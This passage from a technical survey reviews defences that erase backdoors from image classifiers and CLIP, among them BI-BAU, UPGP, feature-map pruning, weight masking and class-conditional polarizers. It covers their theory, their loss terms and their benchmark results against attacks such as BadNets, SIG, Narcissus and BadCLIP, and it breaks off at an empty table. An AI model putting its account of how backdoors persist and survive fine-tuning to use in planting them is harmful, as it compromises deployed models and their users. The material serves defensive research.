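Progressive Backdoor Erasing would train on all three versions, and so would SAU at the start of a repair. BI-BAU should train only on version A.

An example can still meet these conditions without setting off the backdoor. Two networks trained separately have different weaknesses, so a perturbation could exploit an accidental flaw in $f_b$ that $f_c$ lacks and that happens to make $f_b$ predict "plane".

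### The backdoor as one task in a sequence

Zhu and colleagues derive the two conditions from continual learning, the study of networks that learn several tasks one after another. Such networks tend to forget earlier tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and they forget most when the new task resembles the old one. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues try to cause it for the backdoor only.

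In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues observed that a network trained on poisoned data learns the backdoor within about ten epochs and the clean task more slowly afterwards. To separate the two stages, they trained a CIFAR-10 network for 10 epochs on data poisoned with BadNets, then for another 100 on clean images alone. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% at the end.

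Their explanation is that the two tasks change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. The angle between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient was 73° in the separated training and 79° in ordinary poisoned training, and they treat about 70° as perpendicular in a deep network. Training on clean images then hardly changes the weights in the directions that affect the backdoor. If so, a defender needs a task that overlaps with the backdoor, and clean fine-tuning may not overlap enough. In their tests of 14 attacks and 12 defences, the defences did worst against attacks where the angle was small or the output did not depend linearly on the trigger.

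Zhu and colleagues add the repair as a third task. They put the clean task first, then the backdoor task, then the unlearning task, and write $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ for the weights after each. Unlearning is complete if

$$f(x;\theta_u)=f(x;\theta_c)\quad\text{for every clean and every triggered input } x .$$

This is a stricter standard than a low ASR, because triggered images must also get the class that a clean model would give them. Zhu and colleagues do not report recovery accuracy, so their results do not show how close BI-BAU comes to meeting the standard.

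### Which way the weights should move

To get from outputs to weights, Zhu and colleagues treat the network as linear in its weights. Near a starting point $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the output for $x$, and the approximation keeps this list fixed throughout training. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. It describes very wide networks whose weights move only a little. In this regime, the purified model differs from the clean one by

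$$f(x;\theta_u)-f(x;\theta_c)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\big].$$

Complete unlearning requires this difference to be zero. For clean images, the backdoor update $\theta_b-\theta_c$ contributes nothing if the two tasks are perpendicular, so the unlearning update $\theta_u-\theta_b$ must also contribute nothing. For triggered images, the unlearning update must cancel the backdoor update. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning update should point opposite to the backdoor direction and perpendicular to the clean one.

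A model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, illustrates the geometry. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "plane". The score is $w_1$ for a clean picture of a dog and $w_1-2w_2$ for the same picture with the trigger.

| Stage | Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Score, clean | Score, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the clean task | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| After the backdoor task, a move of (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 | −2 |
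| Unlearning by (0, −3) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Unlearning by (0, −4.5) | (4, −1.5) | 4 | 7 |
| Unlearning by (−3, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 | −3 |

The move of $(0,-3)$ undoes the backdoor exactly. Moving 50% farther in that direction does not harm the clean picture's score, because the move is perpendicular to the clean direction. The last move is mostly along the clean direction, so it nearly ruins the clean score, and it leaves the backdoor in place. Training on pictures like version B could have the same effect as this last move.

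Suppose instead that the backdoor task had moved the weights by $(2,4)$, to $(6,4)$. The clean score is 6 and the triggered score is −2, so the backdoor works as before, but its direction is now only 63° from the clean one. A full reversal still leads back to $(4,0)$. But a defender cannot know exactly where to stop, and overshooting by half leads to $(3,-2)$, where the clean score is only 3. Every extra step against the backdoor also lowers the clean score. Zhu and colleagues attribute BI-BAU's loss of accuracy, particularly against Refool, SIG and Narcissus, to this kind of entanglement.

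*UPGP* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) imposes the right angle directly by removing the part of the unlearning gradient that would change the outputs for normal samples. In the entangled example, this turns the reversal $(-2,-4)$ into $(0,-4)$ and leads to $(6,0)$, where both scores are 6. Across six attacks and two network architectures, UPGP lowered the average ASR by 96.34 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 83.68 points, while maintaining accuracy on the main task.

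UPGP uses similar terms but is a different kind of defence. Its "unlearning perturbation" is the change in a model's weights when the model forgets some of its samples. UPGP uses this change to detect the backdoor samples, then removes their effect, so it seems to suit a defender who has the suspect training data. Its results support the idea of protecting the clean direction, but they do not show whether adversarial examples can reveal the backdoor direction.

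### How far the argument holds

Zhu and colleagues call their condition necessary, but the proof shows only that reversing the backdoor update would be sufficient. For example, a third weight that affected neither picture could take any value without changing a score. The proof also does not fully justify the step from weights to images, because it concerns the total unlearning update, whereas the condition applies to the gradient of each adversarial example. The sum of these gradients can point in the right direction even if the individual gradients do not.

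Assuming that the network learns the clean task first is another simplification, since a real network learns the backdoor first. To justify this assumption, Zhu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean data and then on poisoned data, with a few samples of the other kind mixed into each stage. It reached about the same accuracy and ASR as a network trained in the usual way. But they tested only BadNets, and two networks can have the same scores even if their weights moved in different directions.

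The linear approximation may be the weakest assumption. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that networks forget more when their internal features change more during training, and *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) bounds forgetting only for networks that stay close to their starting weights. A backdoored network has developed neurons that respond to the trigger, so its features have changed. The linear approximation probably understates how much of both the clean task and the backdoor it will forget during a repair.

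There is more direct evidence that backdoors have a direction of their own. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, worked with CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They took a backdoored CLIP image classifier and fine-tuned it on 2,000 triggered images with the target label, which reinforces the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights, $\hat\tau$, estimates the backdoor direction. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the original backdoored weights:

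$$\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau .$$

For BadNets, Blended and WaNet on three datasets, this single subtraction brought the ASR below 2% and lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. A direction measured on an ImageNet model also removed the same BadNets trigger from a CIFAR-100 model, where the ASR fell from 99.93% to 0.02%. Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried raising the loss on triggered images directly. This worked about as well for an epoch or two, but then clean accuracy often dropped sharply.

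These results fit the two-weight picture well, but they come from favourable cases. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test SIG, Refool or Narcissus, and they cite earlier findings that tasks separate more cleanly in larger models, so a small ResNet may behave differently. They also had real triggered images in these tests, whereas BI-BAU has to find the direction from adversarial examples.

### A stand-in for the clean model

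The defender can check the first condition, $f_b(\tilde x)=t$, by running the suspect model. Checking the second requires the clean model, which the defender doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a blind inversion problem, which means inferring an unknown input from a measurement without fully knowing the process that produced it. Here the input is the altered image, the measurement is its true label, and the unknown process is the clean model.

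They approach it with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. The model under repair, with weights $\theta$, takes the place of the clean model:

1. Start with a copy of the backdoored model as the stand-in.
2. In the expectation step, hold the stand-in fixed. Search for altered images to which the backdoored model gives the target label and the stand-in gives the true label.
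3. In the maximisation step, hold the images fixed and train the stand-in to give them their true labels.
4. Repeat. A better stand-in should lead to better examples, which should improve the stand-in further.

The formal version seeks the weights that are most probable given the labels. For any distribution $q$ over altered images,

$$\log p(\theta\mid y)=\mathcal L(q,\theta)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\tilde x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x\mid\theta,y)\big).$$

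The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so $\mathcal L$ is a lower bound on the left-hand side. The expectation step chooses $q$ to reduce the divergence, and the maximisation step changes $\theta$ to raise $\mathcal L$. If both steps are exact, the probability on the left never falls. BI-BAU does not keep this guarantee, because it uses projected gradient descent to find a single altered image for each original instead of a distribution, and some of its losses correspond only loosely to probabilities.

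At the start of the procedure, no picture can meet both conditions, because the stand-in is identical to the backdoored model and one model cannot put the same picture in two classes. With the published settings, and leaving out the smaller terms, the search for a dog picture would maximise $\ln p_{\text{plane}}+0.8\ln p_{\text{dog}}$. This sum is highest for a picture that the model rates 56% plane and 44% dog. A picture can meet both conditions only after training has made the two models differ.

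BI-BAU therefore searches for images that only the backdoored model gets wrong, whereas SAU searches for images that the backdoored model and the model under repair get wrong in the same way. BI-BAU's search thus avoids the images that would change the model under repair most. The model still learns from the images it does find as long as it retains part of the backdoor, because the search then cannot make the backdoored model fail without leaving some error in the model under repair, which training can correct.

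### The search loss

When the defender knows the target label, the search maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}}=-\ell_{\text{ce}}\big(f_b(\tilde x),t\big)-\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{kd}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{prior}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and both weights $\lambda$ are 1. The first term rewards images that the backdoored model assigns to the target label.

The second term protects the content of the picture:

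$$\ell_{\text{kd}}=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_b(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big),\qquad \alpha=0.2 .$$

This loss term puts most of its weight on whether the stand-in gives the altered image its true label. The rest goes to how closely the stand-in's class probabilities for the altered image, $p_\theta(\tilde x)$, match the backdoored model's class probabilities for the original, $p_b(x)$. The backdoored model's probabilities are a safe target here because it classifies clean images normally.

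The third term steers the search towards the backdoor direction. Let $z(x)$ be the features that enter the network's last layer, and let $w_b$ and $w$ be the last-layer weights of the backdoored model and the stand-in. Then

$$\ell_{\text{prior}}=\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\;w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\big(\beta+k\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the change in features, $z(\tilde x)-z(x)$, and the original features, $z(x)$. The last layer multiplies features by weights, so the gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weights is simply $z(x)$. A change in features is therefore a change in gradient, and the inner product rewards changes that point from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones.

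The constant $k$ controls how much of the original content can be removed during the search. The cosine part is largest when $\beta=180^\circ-90^\circ k$, so the search favors a change at right angles to the image's own features when $k=1$ and one that directly opposes them when $k=0$. In tests of several attacks, raising $k$ from 0 to 1 gradually improved clean accuracy but tended to leave more of the backdoor in place.

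This term is an imperfect substitute for the condition on the weights, for two reasons. First, the match between features and gradients is exact only for the last layer, which holds about 5,000 of the roughly 11 million weights in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Second, $w_b-w$ starts at zero and then reflects whatever the training has changed, which may or may not be the backdoor.

If the target label is unknown, the search only has to move the backdoored model's prediction away from the true label, so $+\ell_{\text{ce}}(f_b(\tilde x),y)$ replaces the first term. The error no longer has to lead to the attacker's class, so version C of the dog picture would now qualify. The search also starts slowly, because while the two models are identical, the second term cancels four fifths of the push away from the true label.

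### The training loss

For the altered images, the training step minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{out}}=\ell_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\frac{\gamma_1}{1+d^\top F_u d}+\gamma_2\,d^\top F_c\,d,\qquad d=\theta_b-\theta .$$

An ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered clean set is added to these terms. The Fisher information matrices $F_u$ and $F_c$ measure how strongly each weight affects the predictions on the altered and clean images, respectively. The middle term encourages changes to weights that matter for the altered images. The last term comes from elastic weight consolidation, an established remedy for forgetting, and discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images.

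Suppose that one weight affects only clean images and another affects only altered ones, each with a Fisher value of 4, and that $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=1$. Before any change, the last two terms add up to 1. Moving the first weight by one unit raises their total to $1+4=5$, while moving the second lowers it to $1/5=0.2$. These terms therefore favour changing the second weight, but their total is the same whether that weight moves up or down, so only the cross-entropy loss pushes it in the direction that counters the backdoor.

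Zhu and colleagues ran the search for 20 steps and let each pixel change by up to 25 on a scale from 0 to 255, about half the change SAU allows. Repairing a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 took 418 seconds for 20 epochs, compared with 308 for standard training.

The experiments used one group of settings for most attacks and another for attacks with entangled features. The constant $k$ was 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and two adaptive attacks. Lowering $k$ raised the preferred angle from 108° to as much as 162°. For the attacks with entangled features, $\gamma_2$ was also cut from 1 to 0.01 and the learning rate was raised fivefold. As with Progressive Backdoor Erasing, fitting the settings to the attack makes the results somewhat optimistic.

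### Results on convolutional networks

The table gives the average ASR, then clean accuracy, both in percent, with a clean set of 5%. The averages cover eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (both with ResNet-18) and seven on GTSRB (with VGG19). The BTI-DBF defence separates out the features that clean images need, then reconstructs the trigger.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB |
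|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.64 / 89.91 | 99.35 / 47.20 | 86.80 / 96.66 |
| Neural Cleanse | 28.06 / 89.17 | 21.51 / 44.38 | 41.37 / 96.32 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 15.30 / 85.81 | 37.23 / 44.85 | 12.06 / 95.99 |
| BTI-DBF | 16.83 / 85.12 | 1.40 / 41.15 | 6.91 / 97.15 |
| I-BAU | 33.77 / 86.78 | 46.45 / 37.00 | 39.93 / 95.61 |
| SAU | 9.96 / 83.82 | 21.96 / 37.84 | 12.10 / 94.88 |
| BI-BAU, target known | 4.80 / 85.57 | 5.75 / 34.61 | 13.36 / 93.86 |
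| BI-BAU, target unknown | 1.41 / 85.60 | 4.39 / 41.07 | 3.53 / 93.87 |

On CIFAR-10, the version of BI-BAU for an unknown target had the lowest ASR. Its accuracy was 1.8 points higher than SAU's and 1.2 points lower than I-BAU's. The gap between BI-BAU and the other methods was widest for the SIG and Narcissus attacks.

The result on Tiny ImageNet is less clear. Zhu and colleagues report an average ASR of 1.90% and an average accuracy of 39.78% for the unknown-target version, but their figures for the individual attacks average 4.39% and 41.07%, which are the averages shown in the table. BTI-DBF had a lower ASR and about the same accuracy. On GTSRB, BTI-DBF was 3.3 points more accurate than BI-BAU, but its ASR was nearly twice as high.

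BI-BAU did better without the target label, which is surprising because the theory requires examples that receive exactly that label. The difference may be partly noise. In another set of CIFAR-10 results by Zhu and colleagues, covering ten attacks, the ASR was almost the same whether the target was known (3.97%) or not (3.91%). For comparison, they fine-tuned the ten backdoored models on real triggered images with their true labels. This gave an ASR of 0.44% and an accuracy of 87.35%, three points higher than BI-BAU's accuracy without the target label.

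An ablation on four of the attacks separates the terms that protect clean accuracy ($\ell_{\text{kd}}$ and the last term of the training loss) from those that target the backdoor ($\ell_{\text{prior}}$ and the middle term of the training loss).

| Version | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 5.32 | 85.12 |
| with the terms that protect accuracy | 10.15 | 87.08 |
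| with the terms aimed at the backdoor | 3.00 | 80.82 |
| with both (BI-BAU) | 1.60 | 84.16 |

Each group of terms does roughly what Zhu and colleagues intended. Adversarial training alone removed most of the attack success, and nearly all of the remaining success came from BadNets. The extra terms made a much larger difference when an attacker tried to re-activate the backdoor. But each group contains one term from the search and one from the training step, so the ablation cannot show whether the better examples or the penalties on the weights caused the improvement.

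Zhu and colleagues also built two attacks against their own method. During poisoning, they pulled the features of triggered images towards those of the target class to maximize the overlap between the clean and backdoor tasks. BI-BAU still reduced the average ASR to 5.95%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, as expected from the geometry of two directions that are close together.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

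Zhu and colleagues next added a classification layer to CLIP's image encoder, which is a vision transformer, and fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Over ten attacks, the backdoored models had an average ASR of 85.37% and an accuracy of 95.17%. BI-BAU reduced the ASR to 2.94% when the target was known and to 5.40% when it was not, so knowing the target did help here. Accuracy fell to 89.47% and 87.11% respectively, so the repaired models made more than twice as many errors on clean images as before. The researchers did not include any other defence in this test.

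A full CLIP model has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a set of captions such as "a photo of a dog" into features and picks the caption whose features are closest to the image's. To apply BI-BAU to this model, Zhu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy losses with CLIP's loss for matching images to captions. The content term then preserves the pattern of similarities between the images and captions in a batch. In the direction term, they replaced the inner product with the weights by the squared distance between altered and original features. Any large change in features increases this distance, so this version of the search lacks the part that pointed it towards the backdoor.

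They repaired the image encoder with 50,000 image-caption pairs and tested two attacks, BadNets and BadCLIP, the second of which was designed to survive fine-tuning. They report a low ASR for both, with a small loss of accuracy. They compared their method only with CleanCLIP, a 2023 defence that fine-tunes on clean pairs, which left BadCLIP with an ASR of 92.12%.

Stronger competitors now exist. On a larger CLIP model, CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.63%. Abdelraheem and colleagues reached 0.14% on that model by subtracting the backdoor direction, though they needed 1,500 triggered images to measure it. *InverTune* uses an adversarial search to identify the target label, then reconstructs the trigger's effect inside the model and fine-tunes on a small amount of clean data. It reports an average reduction in ASR of 97.87% and a loss of 3.07% in clean accuracy.

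## Using adversarial examples to find and suppress backdoor features

Most of the repairs described so far use adversarial examples as training data and let every weight change. When only a few thousand clean images are available, this retraining can also damage weights unrelated to the backdoor. Several defences instead use adversarial examples to locate the backdoor inside the network and try to leave the rest of the network unchanged.

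### Pruning whole feature maps

Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records where the channel's pattern appears in the image. Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, assume that some of a backdoored network's maps respond to the trigger. A defender with triggered images could simply look for the maps that react to them. Without such images, Huang and Bu disturb one map at a time and check how many errors this causes:

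1. Add a little random noise to each clean image $x$ to get $x'$. Without the noise, the next step would have a gradient of zero.
2. For map $i$, with output $f^i$, compute the gradient of $\|f^i(x)-f^i(x')\|^2$ with respect to the pixels. Change every pixel of $x$ by $1/255$, a single brightness level, in the direction that increases this difference.
3. Run the altered images through the whole network and count how many it still classifies correctly.
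4. Do the same for every map, then rank the maps by this accuracy.
5. Treat the lowest-ranked maps (by default, one in 64) as backdoor-related. Set their weights to zero and adjust their biases to keep their output near zero.
6. Fine-tune the whole network on clean images for ten epochs.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a network with four maps and a defender with 100 clean images:

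| Map | Responds to | Correct after disturbing this map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges | 90 |
| 2 | Fur | 84 |
| 3 | A white square in the corner | 47 |
| 4 | Sky | 88 |

A defender who prunes only one map will prune map 3. Suppose a triggered picture of a dog has a "dog" score of 4 and a "plane" score of 7, and map 3 contributes 6 of those 7 points. Without map 3, the "plane" score drops to 1 and the network outputs "dog". If the defender prunes two maps, the network also loses map 2, and fine-tuning has to make up for the missing information about fur.

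The ranking can also put the wrong map first, because low accuracy means that a map strongly influences the output, which is also true of maps that matter for ordinary images. If the network relied so heavily on fur that disturbing map 2 left only 40 images correct, the defender would prune map 2 first and keep the backdoor.

Huang and Bu tested the method on five attacks (BadNets, Blended, LF, SSBA and WaNet) with a poisoning ratio of 10% and a clean set of 10%, twice the usual size. The table gives their CIFAR-10 averages in percent. Fine-Pruning is an older defence that removes feature maps that are mostly inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes.

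| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.84 | 92.65 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 53.78 | 93.54 | 43.67 |
| Fine-Pruning | 58.63 | 92.45 | 37.20 |
| Adversarial Feature Map Pruning | 2.86 | 92.13 | 87.40 |

The choice of maps seems to matter, since neither fine-tuning alone nor pruning inactive maps came close to this result. Recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images classified with their true label, was also high except on Blended, where it was 74.43%. The average ASR was 0.25% on CIFAR-100 and 0.32% on GTSRB. With the usual 5% clean set on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 3.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 88.4% and recovery accuracy to 79.7%.

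The settings in this comparison may not have suited Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which left an average ASR of 68%, although Mu and colleagues had brought it below 2% with the same method. Huang and Bu chose BadNets to study how many maps to prune. Pruning one map in eight instead of one in 64 lowered accuracy from 91.67% to 87.65% and barely changed the ASR. But fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.51%, so we cannot tell from this test how many maps a harder backdoor occupies. Huang and Bu also do not check whether the pruned maps are the ones that real triggered images activate.

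### Masking individual weights

In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) argue that a whole channel is too large a unit to remove, because it may also carry information the network needs to classify clean images. They saw this problem when they applied Adversarial Neuron Pruning to two CIFAR-10 networks, using 5,000 clean images for each. Average accuracy fell by about 2 points on a ResNet-18 but by 18 points on a small VGG network with six convolutional layers.

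Their method gives each weight its own mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $m$ for the masks and $\odot$ for multiplication element by element, it solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\,L\big(f_{m\odot\theta}(x),y\big)\Big]+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_{m\odot\theta}(x+\Delta),y\big)\Big]+\gamma\,\|m\|_1 .$$

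The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second makes the network resist a universal perturbation $\Delta$, which stands in for the trigger, and the third pushes masks towards zero. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Start from $\Delta=0$ and take several gradient steps that increase the loss on all the clean images together. If $\Delta$ exceeds the budget $\tau$, scale it down.
2. Hold $\Delta$ fixed and take several steps on the masks, which all start at 1, to reduce the whole objective.

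The published pseudocode has the signs of both updates reversed. The search restarts from zero in every round, so it can find another pattern once the masks have suppressed one.

This design is meant to work with very few images. A mask can only shrink the weights the network has already learned, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can set them to any value and so fit ten images perfectly while losing everything else the network learned. Chai and Chen also found that with only ten images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning's weight perturbations no longer push predictions towards the target label, so they search for a perturbation of the input instead.

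The experiments covered five attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate: BadNets, two Trojan attacks, and two attacks with nearly invisible, optimised triggers. Before any defence, the models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5% and a clean accuracy of 88.2%. Each table cell gives the average ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Clean images | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | I-BAU | Adversarial Weight Masking |
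|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17.3 / 85.9 | 10.6 / 85.8 | 11.4 / 86.9 |
| 50 | 12.8 / 72.6 | 95.3 / 63.2 | 12.0 / 78.9 |
| 10 (one per class) | 36.2 / 61.9 | 95.8 / 59.2 | 9.8 / 75.1 |

Like Zeng and colleagues, Chai and Chen treat an ASR of 10% as chance, so their ASRs probably include images of the target class and can't be compared with those in most other papers. They consider a backdoor removed if the ASR is below 15%, but at 15% the trigger could still work on about 6% of images from other classes.

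An ASR well below 10% is suspicious too. With 50 images, the masked model for one Trojan attack had an ASR of 3.43% and a clean accuracy of 80%. If a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, the model must have misclassified at least 65% of those images once they carried the trigger. In that case, the trigger still affects the output, but it moves predictions away from the target label.

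Masking clearly beats the other two methods when data are scarce, but it also makes the network much less accurate on clean images. With one image per class, the error rate on them rose from 12% to 25%. On MobileNet, a lightweight network, removing a Blended backdoor under the same conditions lowered accuracy from 88.83% to 67.87%.

An ablation with ten images separates the effect of the masks from that of the adversarial inputs. Replacing neuron pruning with weight masks, while still perturbing the weights, reduced the average ASR from 36% to 12%. Perturbing the inputs instead of the weights left the ASR at about 12% and raised accuracy from 67% to 76%. The masks therefore accounted for most of the drop in ASR, and the adversarial inputs mainly helped to preserve weights used to classify clean images.

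Chai and Chen also tried masking only one layer of the small VGG network at a time. The backdoor was easier to stop early in the network, before its effect had spread. Masking any one of the first three convolutional layers brought the ASR below 10%, while masking only the last one left it at 60%. (They label this test CIFAR-10, but the figure for masking all layers matches their GTSRB results.)

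They also planted three triggers in one model to see whether a search for a single pattern would miss some. With ten images, masking reduced each trigger's success rate to between 10% and 16%. The reported combined rate, which is supposed to count images on which any of the three triggers works, is 8.47%. A combined rate cannot be lower than the separate rates, so that figure must be wrong or measure something else.

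### Adding a filter to a frozen network

Pruning and masking can only weaken existing connections. In *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) leave the original network unchanged and insert one new layer near the end. They name the layer after the optical polarizer, which lets through light waves with one orientation and blocks the others.

The layer is a $1\times1$ convolution followed by batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. At every position $u$ in the feature maps, it replaces the list of channel values $m(u)$ with a linear mixture of them,

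$$m'(u)=A\,m(u)+c .$$

The layer initially changes nothing, and training adjusts only $A$ and $c$. Mixing channels can remove a backdoor that pruning cannot. Suppose channel 1 responds to both fur and the trigger, while channel 2 responds only to the trigger. A clean dog image gives the values $(4,0)$ and a triggered one gives $(8,2)$. Pruning channel 1 would also remove the response to fur, but a filter that subtracts twice channel 2 from channel 1 and sets channel 2 to zero maps both images to $(4,0)$.

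In the original version, the Neural Polarizer Defense, training alternates between making adversarial examples and updating the filter:

1. For each clean image, take the model's second choice of class, $y'$, as a guess at the attacker's target.
2. Run a targeted search for a perturbation that makes the model output $y'$.
3. Update the filter to lower the probability of $y'$ and raise that of the true class on the altered image, and to keep the unaltered image correctly classified.

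SAU has a similar loss for the wrong class but lacks the polarizer's extra term, which requires the true class to score highest. Because of this term, the polarizer should leave fewer triggered images classified as some other wrong class, but Zhu and colleagues do not include recovery accuracy among their main metrics.

The guess in step 1 affected whether the repair worked. On a CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan backdoor, Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of making the adversarial examples. Examples aimed at the attacker's real target removed the backdoor steadily, with little loss of accuracy, while examples aimed at a wrong target failed to remove it. With random targets or an untargeted search, the ASR kept rising and falling during training. The comparison covered only one attack and one kind of repair. BI-BAU, which retrains the whole network, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 without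 the target label than with it.

The class-conditional version doesn't have to guess the attack's target class, because a successful attack makes the backdoored model output that class. The defended system first runs each input through the original network to get a predicted class, such as "plane". It then runs the input again with a filter trained to resist perturbations towards "plane", and uses the output of this second pass as the final answer. Images of real planes go through the same filter, so it must suppress false evidence for planes while keeping the real evidence.

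One variant trains a separate filter for every class, which took 504 minutes on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Two other variants need less computation because all classes share one filter. The first adds a predefined map for the predicted class as an extra input channel. The second uses the predicted class to reweight the channels, and it took 8.5 minutes.

The CIFAR-10 tests used a PreAct-ResNet18, a 10% poisoning rate and a 5% clean set. The table gives averages, in percent, over nine of the ten attacks.

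| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.70 | 93.03 |
| I-BAU | 5.94 | 88.77 |
| SAU | 2.90 | 88.93 |
| Neural polarizer, guessed target | 1.65 | 90.81 |
| Class-conditional, separate filters | 1.15 | 91.87 |
| Class-conditional, extra channel | 1.20 | 91.75 |
| Class-conditional, reweighted channels | 0.54 | 91.95 |

The differences in ASR are too small to mean much, but the best variant lost only about one point of accuracy while SAU lost four. Much of SAU's average loss comes from one result, an accuracy of 72.68% on LF; without it, the average loss would be about two points. The filter also needs little data. With 50 clean images, the variant that reweights channels averaged an ASR of 3.46% and an accuracy of 88.88% over seven attacks.

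Because the original weights never change, the backdoor remains and works again if the filter is removed. The defender can also use the remaining backdoor to detect triggered inputs, by comparing the outputs with and without the filter and flagging any input on which they differ. In tests of eight attacks, this caught 99.68% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 5.52% of clean ones.

### What the feature maps look like

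Zhu and colleagues also inspected the features directly. They ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the trigger changed them, then displayed the feature maps of triggered images with and without the filter. The top-ranked maps had bright areas in the backdoored model, which disappeared when the filter was added.

Zhu and colleagues used a second set of images to check whether ordinary features survive the filter. They computed the main feature direction for clean images and for triggered images, then measured the features along each. The filter left clean features almost unchanged. It weakened triggered features along the triggered direction, but they remained strong along the clean one.

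This fits the idea of a filter better than a low ASR alone would, since a layer that merely scrambled triggered images could also lower the ASR. But the pictures show the layer directly after the filter, so any filter that stops the backdoor will probably weaken the features that drive it. The pictures also do not show that adversarial examples activate those features.

### Searching the features instead of the image

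Zheng and colleagues introduced trigger-activated change, the difference between a neuron's activation on a triggered image and on the clean original. A defender needs the trigger to compute it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for the latent representation, the features that enter the network's last layer.

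Their search takes place in feature space, so it never alters an image. Let $\hat x_i$ be the features of clean image $i$, and $w_k$ the last-layer weights of class $k$. For each class, the method finds the shortest shift $s_k$ that would move all the clean images into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\;\text{for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k .$$

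(The formula leaves out the last layer's bias terms, as the paper does.) The shift is a universal perturbation applied to features instead of pixels. Because the last layer is linear, the problem is convex and a standard solver can find the exact optimum, whereas a search through a deep network may stop at a worse solution. The drawback is that the resulting features may not correspond to any real image.

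A classifier with two features shows why a backdoor makes the shift short. Suppose the "dog" score is the first feature and the "plane" score is twice the second, which responds to the trigger. The most dog-like clean image has features $(5,0)$, and the shortest shift that makes it a plane is $(-1,2)$, which has length 2.24. If the weight on the second feature were 0.5 instead of 2, the shortest shift would be $(-4,2)$, twice as long. A real trigger that raised only the second feature would need a shift of at least $(0,2.5)$. The reconstructed shift, $(-1,2)$, is close to this but also lowers the "dog" score, which the trigger would not do.

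Iwahana and colleagues then look for a class whose shift is unusually short. They subtract the mean length from each class's length and divide by the standard deviation, and on CIFAR-10 they flag a class that scores below $-2.0$. The target class scored between $-2.35$ and $-2.92$ in six backdoored models, while the lowest score in a clean model was $-1.48$. Finally, they fine-tune the network to give the true label both to the clean features and to the same features shifted by $s_p$, the shift for the flagged class $p$:

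$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,L\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W^\top(\hat x_i+s_p)+b),\,y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the last layer.

The tests covered BadNets, Trojan, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA, an attack that learns a nearly invisible trigger. They used 10% poisoning and a 5% clean set. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model, favouring weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy, in percent.

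| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
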